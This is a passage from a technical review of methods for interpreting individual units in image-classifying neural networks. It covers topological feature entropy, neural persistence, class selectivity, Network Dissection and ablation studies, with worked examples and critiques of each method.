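Giusti and colleagues applied clique topology to tables of correlations between neurons in a rat's brain. The number in row 2 and column 7 is the correlation between neurons 2 and 7, so an edge between them has a clear meaning. The table is symmetric from the start, and renumbering the neurons doesn't change the holes.

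In a feature map, however, row 2 and column 2 are different strips of the image. The method still represents them with one vertex because they have the same number. As a result, the holes depend on where a pattern is in the map. For example, the holes from a bright 3 × 3 block in rows 1 to 3 can change with the columns it occupies.

| Columns of the block | Edges | Vertices | Loops before filling | Loops closed by triangles | Holes |
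|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row of the table, the block lies on the diagonal. Three of its positions add no edge, and the other six form three mirrored pairs, which give the edges 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3. These edges form a single triangle, which the method fills. In the last row, every edge joins one of the vertices 1, 2 and 3 to one of the vertices 4, 5 and 6. A triangle would need an edge within one of these groups, so no triangles form and all four loops stay open. Moving the block one column to the right, from columns 3–5 to columns 4–6, raises the number of holes from zero to four.

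The birth time changes too. The block on the diagonal can never produce a hole, whatever the relative brightness of its nine positions, whereas the block in columns 4–6 always does. Its six vertices can have at most five edges without forming a loop, so if its nine activations are the largest in the map and all differ, the birth time is 4, 5 or 6.

Zhao and Zhang (2020) presented the first version of the method in *A topological approach to exploring convolutional neural networks*. They stated that the pattern depends on relative rather than absolute placement and does not change when the image shifts. This is true only if the pattern moves by as many rows as columns, which amounts to renumbering the vertices. The introduction to the ICLR paper claims only that rescaling does not affect the score.

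They argue that a spatial pattern is a regular relationship between row and column numbers, and that a graph is a natural way to model relationships. This is a reason to use some graph, but it doesn't justify giving row 2 and column 2 the same vertex. A graph with one vertex for each position, and edges between neighbouring positions, would also represent spatial relationships, and moving a pattern within the map would not change its holes.

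Position matters because objects don't always appear in the same part of a photograph. Suppose a unit detects partridge heads perfectly, producing a small bright block wherever there is one. A head near the top right corner gives a birth time of 4, 5 or 6. A head in the exact centre lies on the diagonal, so the birth time depends on much weaker activations elsewhere, or doesn't exist. Mirroring a photograph can also change the birth time, by moving a block from the top left corner, which is on the diagonal, to the top right, which isn't. The unit detects heads equally well in every case, but its entropy could be high.

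Conversely, a unit can have low feature entropy even when its output has nothing to do with the content of the images. If a unit produced one 3 × 3 block per image at random places away from the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere, its birth times could take only three values. Its feature entropy would be at most ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 1.87 for the trained unit that Zhao and Zhang use as their main example.

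The score still has some meaning, and trained units did score lower than random ones in Zhao and Zhang's tests. But a low score doesn't prove that a unit shows the same visual pattern across a class.

The size of the map also affects the score. A 14 × 14 map has 14 vertices and 91 possible edges, while a 224 × 224 map has 224 vertices and 24,976 possible edges. If the bright positions are scattered at random, the larger graph usually needs many more edges before its first loop forms, and its birth times span a wider range. A layer with larger maps can therefore have a higher feature entropy for reasons unrelated to what its units have learned.

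### Units with few birth times

The selective rate, ε, is the share of a class's images for which a unit has a birth time. It can be low even in a trained network. In the 2021 version of the work, one unit in VGG16's last convolutional layer had a birth time for only 26% of hognose snake images.

A very low selective rate would make the entropy misleading. If a unit had a birth time for just one image in 100, there would be no variation to measure and the entropy would be close to 0, the best possible score. Zhao and Zhang therefore use a different formula when ε is below 0.1:

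feature entropy = (1 - ε) × ln N,

where N is the number of images. This gives nearly useless units a score close to ln N, the highest possible entropy.

The rule causes a large jump in the score at the threshold. With 100 images, a unit that has birth times for nine of them scores 0.91 × ln 100, or 4.19, even if all nine are identical. A unit with ten birth times scores at most ln 10, or 2.30, which it reaches when all ten are different. One extra birth time lowers the score by at least 1.89. If a tenth of a layer's units each lost one birth time and fell below the threshold, the layer's average score would rise by at least 0.19.

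This calculation assumes that each share in Shannon's formula is a fraction of the images that have a birth time. The printed formula instead divides by all the images in the sample. Ten different birth times would then have a share of 0.01 each and give only 0.46. Ten identical ones would give 0.23 instead of 0. The shares would add up to 0.1 rather than 1, so the result would not be a true entropy, and the jump at the threshold would be even larger.

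A simple way to avoid the jump is to report the entropy and the selective rate separately, as Zhao and Zhang do in many of their comparisons. To rank units within one network, they divide the entropy by the selective rate. If two units have an entropy of 1.5, but one has birth times for 75% of images and the other for 25%, they score 2 and 6. The division works less well for very consistent units, because an entropy of 0 stays 0 at any selective rate.

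### Cubical complexes

A cubical complex offers a more direct way to find holes in an image. *Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining* (2026) defines it as a shape made of points, edges and squares (and cubes in three dimensions). Each pixel is added to the shape as a cell at the pixel's position. *Evaluating the Generalizability and Explainability of Firn Image Classification with Topological Features* (2025) uses this approach for images of firn, which is old, compacted snow. A hole in a cubical complex is a darker area surrounded by brighter pixels, so a person could see it in the image.

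The two methods can give very different results for the same pattern:

| Bright positions | Holes in the clique complex | Holes in the cubical complex |
|---|---|---|
| Solid block, rows 1–3, columns 4–6 | 4 | 0 |
| The same block without its centre | 3 | 1 |
| Solid block, rows 1–3, columns 1–3 | 0 | 0 |
| The same block without its centre | 0 | 1 |

Removing the centre of the first block creates a visible hole, but it also removes an edge, which lowers the count in the clique complex. On the diagonal, the clique complex doesn't detect the ring.

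Zhao and Zhang tried cubical complexes while keeping the rest of their method the same. Almost 95% of images had no birth time, especially in the deeper layers, so they could not measure how consistent the birth times were. This is a good practical reason not to use cubical complexes here, but it also suggests that the maps rarely contain visible rings. When the clique method finds a hole in a map without a visible ring, the hole comes from the way the method numbers rows and columns.

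### Other summaries and the number of images

The birth time depends only on the start of the Betti curve, which lists the number of holes at each step. In the worked example, the curve begins 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Zhao and Zhang also tried two summaries of the whole curve, its maximum (the largest number of holes at any step) and its integral (the sum of the number of holes over all steps). They calculated the entropy of each summary across images in the same way.

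| | Birth time | Maximum | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example unit | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Average of the last convolutional layer, one class | 2.01 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| Average of the last convolutional layer, 100 classes | 2.07 | 2.13 | 2.17 |

The three summaries give similar results, and Zhao and Zhang estimate that calculating the whole curve can take hundreds of times as long, so the birth time is the sensible choice. However, similar averages don't show that the summaries rank individual units in the same order. All three also come from the same graphs, so their agreement doesn't show whether the graphs describe the maps well.

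To find out how many images the method needs, Zhao and Zhang used a class with about 1,300 training images. They drew 100 random samples each of 50, 100 and 500 images and recalculated the example unit's entropy for each sample. The results were close to the full-class value with 100 or 500 images but widely scattered with 50. The average over the last layer's 512 units also changed little between 100 and 1,300 images, so they chose to use 100.

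A sample of 100 images may be too small for units with a low selective rate. At a rate of 26%, it provides only 26 birth times. So small a set will probably miss some of the less common birth times, which tends to make the entropy too low. It would be safer to keep adding images until each unit has about 100 birth times, or to repeat the sampling and report how much each unit's score varies.

For units below the threshold of 0.1, the score includes ln N, so it rises with the number of images, N. A unit with a selective rate of 9% would score 4.19 with 100 images and 6.52 with 1,300, although its behaviour is the same. The stable layer average suggests that few units in Zhao and Zhang's example fell below the threshold. In a network where many do, scores for two layers or models are comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images.

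## What tests of topological measures have found

Zhao and Zhang, who invented feature entropy, ran all the tests of it described here. They used VGG16 trained on ImageNet for their main results and repeated most of them on ResNet34, a deeper image classifier.

In the trained VGG16, average feature entropy fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Ballester and colleagues point out that an untrained VGG16 showed no such fall. Both networks have the same map sizes, so the smaller maps in deeper layers can't explain the trend on their own. In ResNet34, entropy also fell with depth, and every layer scored higher in the untrained network than in the trained one.

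Each block in ResNet34 has two convolutional layers, followed by a shortcut that adds the block's input to their output. In the three blocks that Zhao and Zhang examined, entropy rose from the first layer to the second, then fell below its starting level after the shortcut. They attribute the rise to the second layer having no ReLU of its own. Layers are therefore best compared at the same point in each block.

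During training, the entropy of the last convolutional layer fell along with the training loss. Ballester and colleagues take this as a sign that feature entropy indicates how well a network handles new images. But the training loss can keep falling while a network overfits, so the fact that entropy fell with it is weak evidence for their interpretation.

Training adjusts each unit's weights in small steps and leaves the units' numbering unchanged, so Zhao and Zhang could have plotted the entropy of a single unit, such as unit 133, over time. Instead, they pooled the birth times of all 512 units at each epoch because they believed that training shuffles the numbering.

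The 2020 version of the method did compare each unit with its own untrained state. Zhao and Zhang proposed adding up how far a unit's entropy falls during training for each class, ignoring classes for which it rises. This counts random fluctuations as learning. If a unit's entropy fell by 0.2 for five classes and rose by 0.2 for five others, the unit would score 1.0, whereas adding up all the changes would give 0.

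### Rescaling and random units

To test whether scores depend on scale, Zhao and Zhang halved the pixel values of the images, the filter weights, or both. These are the results for one ResNet34 unit:

| Halved | Accuracy | L1 norm | Share of zeros | Class selectivity | Feature entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 122.1 | 4.79% | 0.47 | 1.71 |
| Images | 0.80 | 60.9 | 4.81% | 0.23 | 1.72 |
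| Filters | 0.81 | 61.1 | 4.79% | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| Both | 0.77 | 30.4 | 4.83% | 0.07 | 1.74 |

On VGG16, halving the values of both the filters and the images lowered the L1 norm from 29.5 to 7.2, while feature entropy only rose from 1.87 to 1.92. Feature entropy is stable under halved filters by definition, since birth times depend only on the order of the activations. Halving the images can change that order, because the network's biases keep their original size and so have more influence on the result.

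The table is unfair to class selectivity because Zhao and Zhang used a generalised version of the index, from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, that depends on scale. The original index would have passed. It takes the difference between a unit's mean activation for its preferred class and its mean for other classes, and divides it by the sum of the two means. Means of 6 and 2 give 4/8, or 0.5, and halving them gives 2/4, the same value.

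The comparison with random units is more informative, because the definition of feature entropy doesn't guarantee the result. The last column gives the difference between the trained unit and the random average, divided by the random units' standard deviation. NISP is a pruning score that uses the sizes of the weights to pass importance back, layer by layer, from the final layers.

| Network and score | Trained unit | Random units, average (standard deviation) | Difference in standard deviations |
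|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, feature entropy | 1.87 | 2.87 (0.22) | 4.5 |
| VGG16, NISP | 72.37 | 19.27 (2.98) | 17.8 |
| ResNet34, feature entropy | 1.71 | 2.08 (0.29) | 1.3 |
| ResNet34, class selectivity | 0.47 | 0.02 (0.013) | 35 |

Feature entropy separated the trained unit from random units clearly on VGG16 but only weakly on ResNet34. If the random units' scores on ResNet34 are normally distributed, about one in ten would be better than the trained unit's. NISP and class selectivity separated trained from random much more sharply, although the versions tested both fail the rescaling check. Each comparison involves only one trained unit. Scores for all 512 units in the layer would show how much the trained and random distributions overlap.

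### Networks that perform differently on new images

Zhao and Zhang trained four VGG16 networks, with test accuracies from 0.378 to 0.657, to see whether feature entropy can rank networks of the same design. In the last convolutional layers, the networks with higher test accuracy had lower entropy.

However, training accuracy rose across the four networks as test accuracy fell, so entropy could reflect how closely a network fits its training images. If so, entropy would have to rise with closer fit across networks, even though it fell as the fit improved within a single run. Four networks are too few to separate these explanations.

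A second experiment comes closer. Zhao and Zhang trained five networks on ImageNet after corrupting the labels of up to 80% of the training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. They did this for both designs. The ResNet34 networks had the following accuracies:

| Corrupted labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| 20% | 0.982 | 0.382 |
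| 40% | 0.991 | 0.229 |
| 60% | 0.995 | 0.102 |
| 80% | 0.991 | 0.036 |

Entropy rose as test accuracy fell even among the last four networks, which fit their training labels almost equally well. Training accuracy therefore can't explain the differences between them.

The penalty for units with few birth times makes these scores hard to interpret. In the VGG16 networks with corrupted labels, many units had a selective rate below 0.1, and the penalty formula produced the high entropies. If every unit in a layer scored 2.0 and half of them then dropped to a selective rate of 5%, the layer's average would rise to 3.19, even though the other units were as consistent as before. Counting the units that rarely have a birth time would have detected the same change.

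Corrupted labels are also an extreme case. A network with a test accuracy of 0.036 is clearly bad, but an engineer usually chooses between networks that differ by a percentage point or two. A stronger test would train many networks on correct labels to the same training accuracy and check whether entropy predicts their test accuracy better than the selective rate does.

### Four categories of unit

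The first version of the paper, from 2021, contains an experiment on individual units that focuses on one class, hognose snakes. Zhao and Zhang ranked the units in VGG16's last convolutional layer by selective rate divided by feature entropy. They then switched off the whole layer, restored the units one at a time from best to worst, and recorded the accuracy on training and test images. They divided the units into four categories according to what happened as each group returned:

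| Category | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Rises | Rises |
| Overfitted | Rises | Falls |
| Generalising | Doesn't rise | Rises |
| Confusing | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |

In a standard pretrained network, accuracy peaked with only the best 18 units and was lower with all 512. Overfitted units appeared in networks that did much better on training images than on test images. The most extreme of these networks had an accuracy of 0.95 in training and 0.10 in testing.

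The categories depend on the order in which the units are restored. If two units are identical, whichever is restored first may raise accuracy and the other add nothing, so the first could count as core and the second as confusing. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that confusing units may be core units for other classes. A unit that detects car wheels, for example, can only interfere with recognizing snakes.

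The test curves are also imprecise. The four reported test accuracies (0.46, 0.44, 0.22 and 0.10) are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they were measured on ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. If so, a single image would move the curve by two percentage points, which could easily shift the boundary between two categories.

The top of the ranking was fairly stable across samples of 100 training images. The units that most often ranked near the top did so in over 90% of samples. A ranking based on the 50 validation images was worse at identifying the units whose removal does the most damage. Zhao and Zhang attribute this to the network not having seen those images, but halving the sample size would also make the ranking noisier.

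### Ablation and pruning

The later version, presented at ICLR, compares feature entropy with other scores as ways to choose which units to remove. When Zhao and Zhang removed the best-scoring units first, test accuracy for one class fell to zero after about 38 of the 512 units. When they removed the worst-scoring units first, accuracy rose from 54% to 100% by the time 96% of the units were gone.

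That rise is less surprising given that it covers images of only one class. A network that assigned every photograph to one class would be 100% accurate on that class. Zhao and Zhang therefore repeated the test for all 1,000 classes using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on a class's own images and the accuracy on all other images. The full network scored 0.759.

They also pruned half the units from VGG16's convolutional layers and retrained it. For this they averaged each unit's entropy over 100 classes, since a unit that is useless for one class may be essential for another. The network's accuracy before pruning was 65.71%. FPGM, the last score in the table, sums the distances between a filter's weights and those of the other filters in its layer.

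| Score used to choose units | Balanced accuracy after removal for one class | Accuracy lost after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Feature entropy | 0.945 | 0.42 points |
| L1 norm | 0.928 | 1.03 points |
| Class selectivity | 0.917 | 0.38 points |
| Share of zeros | 0.873 | 1.59 points |
| NISP | 0.838 | 0.92 points |
| FPGM | 0.789 | 0.59 points |

Feature entropy was the best score in the first test, though the L1 norm came close and is far simpler to compute. In the second test, class selectivity did slightly better than feature entropy. Neither test included random removal for comparison, so retraining could account for much of the pruning result. The pruned network processed images about 2.5 times as fast, but any method that removed the same number of units would give the same speedup.

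### The shape of a layer's activations

Other researchers apply topology to whole layers. They treat each input as a point whose coordinates are the activations of the layer's units, and study the shape of the cloud of points. This avoids treating row 2 and column 2 of an image as the same vertex, because distances between points don't depend on the order of the units.

The standard method is persistent homology. It joins all points within a given distance of each other and counts the separate pieces and holes. As the distance grows, pieces merge, and holes appear and later fill in. The range of distances over which a piece or hole exists is its persistence. Holes with high persistence usually reflect the data's real shape, while those with low persistence are usually noise.

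Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, used this approach to follow data through fully connected networks. In these networks, every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and there are no feature maps. The researchers built artificial datasets with known shapes. In one, the first class was nine separate discs and the second was a larger disc with nine holes, one around each small disc. Others used interlocking rings and nested spheres. The researchers trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks made almost no errors.

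By the final layer, each class had nearly always become a single piece with no holes. This is close to what perfect classification requires, because the networks had to send all members of a class to nearly the same output. Most of the simplification happened in the later layers, and it was faster with ReLU than with tanh. Naitzat and colleagues explain that ReLU can collapse a whole region onto one point by setting negative values to zero, while tanh keeps different values different, except for rounding errors.

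To compare layers, they measured the distance between two points by counting steps through a network of nearest neighbours. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't affect this measure, but rescaling individual units can. Suppose three images have activations of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) on two units. The second image is the nearest neighbour of the first. If the first unit's activations are multiplied by four, the second image moves to (4, 0), and the third becomes the nearest.

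Computing a single Betti number took up to 30 minutes for a layer of 50 units. In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues considered such computations largely infeasible for datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, made large image networks manageable by drawing a simplified map of the activations with a method called Mapper. They ran 300,000 images through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activations of all a layer's units at one random position in each image. The method then works as follows:

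1. Calculate the length of each list of activations.
2. Divide the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group similar lists into clusters.
4. Draw a dot for each cluster, and join two dots if their clusters share any lists.

The result is a graph with branches and loops that a user can explore. In one layer, a cluster of 381 lists came mainly from images of rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs, which seem to have little in common. Two branches led away from it, one containing mostly animal legs and the other mostly human faces. The rugby and elephant photographs included both, and the wig photographs included faces.

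To check that this fork was real, Rathore and colleagues took about 86,000 lists from the surrounding region and projected them onto a plane. The lists from the fork formed clusters that were separable from their neighbours. This is useful evidence, but they displayed different forks with different settings. In the last layer of a ResNet18, they used 40 intervals with 20% overlap for a fork between horses and deer, and 100 intervals with 40% overlap for one between frogs and cats. Someone who tries enough settings may find a striking fork by chance. A fork would be more convincing if it persisted across settings and did not appear in an untrained network.

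More recent tools also treat activations as clouds of points. *HOLE* (2025) collects activations while a network is running and visualises their persistent homology, which avoids committing to one distance or a fixed number of clusters. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) examines how topology changes across the layers of fully connected networks. *Classification of Histopathology Slides with Persistent Homology Convolutions* (2025) makes topology part of the classifier. It computes persistent homology in a small window that slides across a tissue image, as a filter does, and uses the results to distinguish tumour classes. None of these three methods gives an individual unit a score comparable to feature entropy.

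### The shape of filters and weights

Gabrielsson and Carlsson studied learned filters in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018). A three-by-three filter has nine weights, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space, and a layer's filters form a cloud of points. If a layer had edge detectors for every angle, their points would form a loop, because rotating an edge through a full turn returns it to its starting position. They found that changes in the filters' topology during training correlated with performance on test data. Their method describes the filters as a group, so it can show that a layer covers every angle but not whether a particular filter is useful.

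Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, used the weights that connect one layer's units to the next. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the network. Then they treat units as vertices and add the connections from strongest to weakest, recording each one that joins two separate pieces. If the recorded weights are w₁, w₂, ..., the layer's neural persistence is

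NP = √(1 + (1 - w₁)² + (1 - w₂)² + ...).

Suppose two units, A and B, feed into two others, C and D. The weights are 1 for A-C, 0.8 for A-D, 0.5 for B-C and 0.2 for B-D. The first three connections join all four units, so the last one is left out of the calculation. The neural persistence is √(1 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.25), or 1.14. Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's result by its upper bound and average these values over the layers. The score is high when a few connections are much stronger than the rest.

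Single-layer networks trained on MNIST had clearly different neural persistence scores from random ones. Rieck and colleagues also stopped training once neural persistence no longer rose. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this ended training half an epoch earlier on average than the usual method and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. Unlike the usual method, it does not require a separate set of labelled images.

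Neural persistence did not work as a measure of quality. In deeper networks, it showed no correlation with accuracy. Networks with final scores between 0.90 and 0.95 had accuracies from about 10% to 86%. An untrained network could score 0.90 if it started with a few large weights and many tiny ones. The stopping rule also transferred poorly to convolutional layers, where it reduced accuracy by up to 4%.

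In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) investigated what neural persistence measures. Their mathematical analysis suggested that it reflects the variance of the weights and whether the large weights are concentrated on a few units. They tested the second factor by shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves the variance but destroys any concentration.

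In single-layer networks, shuffling changed neural persistence substantially. In deeper networks, it made a detectable difference in 60 of 72 first layers but in none of the 144 later ones. The variance is therefore the main influence on neural persistence in later layers. For single-layer networks trained on the same dataset, the logarithm of the variance accounted for about 99% of the differences in neural persistence, and the relationship was also roughly linear in deeper networks. Using variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training lengthened training by two epochs on average and gave slightly higher accuracy. Variance also takes much less computation.

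Their replacement, deep graph persistence, makes two changes. First, it standardises each layer's weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the original method, one huge weight could make the weights in every other layer look tiny. Standardising also cancels the effect of multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same factor, but not the effect of multiplying individual units' weights by different factors.

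Second, it uses complete paths through the network. A path is as strong as its weakest connection, and each pair of input and output units gets the strength of its strongest path. For example, if one path has weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the pair gets 0.5. The method then computes neural persistence from the values for all pairs.

Deep graph persistence did not depend on variance in the same way, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues had more success using it to detect corrupted images. They multiplied each weight by the activation passing through it, so that the result depended on the image. With batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the new method detected random noise 51% of the time, compared with 31% for an earlier method based on neural persistence. But it detected blurring only 11% of the time and was worse than the alternatives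 at detecting rotation and zoom.

On MNIST, the earlier method detected noise 37% of the time. Standardising the weights alone raised this to 75%, using complete paths alone raised it to 68%, and doing both raised it to 79%.

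## Class selectivity, concept overlap and ablation tests

Feature entropy rates how consistent a unit's maps are, while two other scores describe what the unit responds to. The class selectivity index compares a unit's responses across the classes the network sorts images into. Network Dissection compares the unit's active regions with outlines of things people can name, such as grass or wheels.

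### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience, where similar formulas describe how strongly a brain cell prefers one kind of stimulus. They average each feature map over all its positions, then average the results over the test images of each class. If a is the average for the unit's preferred class and b is the average for all other classes, then

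selectivity = (a - b) / (a + b).

A unit whose activation averages 0.8 for cows and 0.2 for other animals has a selectivity of (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Halving both averages doesn't change this. After ReLU, the index ranges from 0 for a unit with the same average for every class to 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Dead units count as 0.

Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score. For example, if a unit's averages for ten classes are 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9, its selectivity is only 0.15. If its responses hardly varied within each class, that unit alone could identify all ten. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which also measures information spread across several classes, and got similar results.

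High scores can be misleading too. If a unit responds equally to ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to nothing else, a is 1, b is 9/999, and the selectivity is 0.98.

A unit whose responses don't depend on class will also score above 0, because a is the highest of many averages. If the standard deviation of such a unit's responses equals their mean, its expected score is about 0.03 with ten classes of 1,000 images each (the CIFAR-10 test set) and about 0.19 with 1,000 classes of 50 (the ImageNet validation set). Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

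### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several labelled image collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method scores a unit as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. This is the unit's threshold.
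2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation. For example, neighbouring activations of 2 and 10 might become 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 7, these would be the pixels with 8 and 10.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
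5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

Here is the calculation for one unit, the concept "grass" and two images:

| Image | Marked pixels | Grass pixels | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 100 | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Football pitch | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 480 | 80 | 520 |

The IoU is 80 / 520, or 0.15. Network Dissection adds up the pixels across images before dividing, so images with large regions count for more. Averaging the two images' ratios instead would give 0.28. Rescaling a unit doesn't change its IoU, because the threshold scales with the activations.

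A cut-off of 0.04 sounds low, but the fixed threshold limits how high the IoU can be. If sky covers 10% of all pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of them, all within the sky, the IoU is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, even the best possible unit can't exceed 0.04. (This assumes that the unit marks 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for that concept.)

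A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no recognisable role. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit in VGG16 whose IoU for aeroplanes was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its highest activation separated ImageNet's aeroplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports that many of its learned concept detectors scored below 0.04 but still responded to a single concept. In the original study, Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

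A unit can also get a poor label because Broden lacks the right one. Human raters described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

The types of concept change with depth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the AlexNet units for which human raters had confirmed a description:

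| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

In the 2020 study, the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes had detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The layer two before it had detectors for 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 2017 ones, because Bau and colleagues raised the share of marked positions to 1% and used a segmentation network instead of human labels.

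Network Dissection distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. An AlexNet with random weights had the fewest distinct concepts of all the networks in the 2017 comparison, and randomly rotating a trained layer's activations reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%. But networks with more concepts aren't always more accurate. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplifying the layers after it produced many more concepts, but accuracy fell by about 0.5%. Adding batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of concepts, yet accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

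### Removing selective units

Ablation tests whether a network needs a unit. The researcher sets the unit's map to zero for every image and measures the network's accuracy without retraining it. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing the map with its average lowered accuracy more than setting it to zero.

They removed units one at a time from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and -0.428 on CIFAR-10, so removing the more selective units in the CIFAR-10 network tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that highly selective units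 might even be harmful.

The correlation of -0.428 partly reflects depth. Selectivity increased with depth, while removing units did the most damage in early layers, so combining all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect within any of them. In separate calculations for each layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

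Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides what happens to individual classes. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing one AlexNet unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. Because Places has 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

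For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Some of these losses could be due to chance, because each is the largest among hundreds of classes. Suppose removing a unit changes the result for a random 5% of images, half of them for the better. The worst-hit class would lose about 5 points on Places, which has 200 validation images per class, and about 10 points on ImageNet, which has 50. The bed and waterfall losses are too large to explain this way. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a random combination of units (a direction) usually did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit.

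In their data, more selective units caused less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. They called the second relationship particularly strong. A later review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), reported this correlation as about -0.22 and called it relatively weak. The sign is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. Squaring the correlation shows that selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were not. The review appears to describe the same experiment, and Barrett and Morcos also co-wrote the disputed paper.

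Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others. It was right for 38.1% of units when using their selectivity for every class and 38.7% when using their IoU for every concept. Both results are far better than guessing among 365 classes. The difference between them is negligible, at about three of the 512 units that the two test networks together have in this layer.

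In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG16. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a class on training images, then tested the effect of removing groups on new images. The task was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
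|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units reduced the average accuracy on the two-way task to 53.0%. This is strong evidence that a class can depend on a small group of units. It doesn't show that the group can be found using selectivity or IoU, because the units were ranked by ablation. However, units that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to have a higher IoU.

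### Why removing one unit can be misleading

If two units supply the same information, like the grass unit and its neighbour in the first section, ablating them one at a time can make both look useless, even though the network needs at least one of them.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of one digit when either unit was removed, but not when both were. The researchers interpreted such effects as redundancy.

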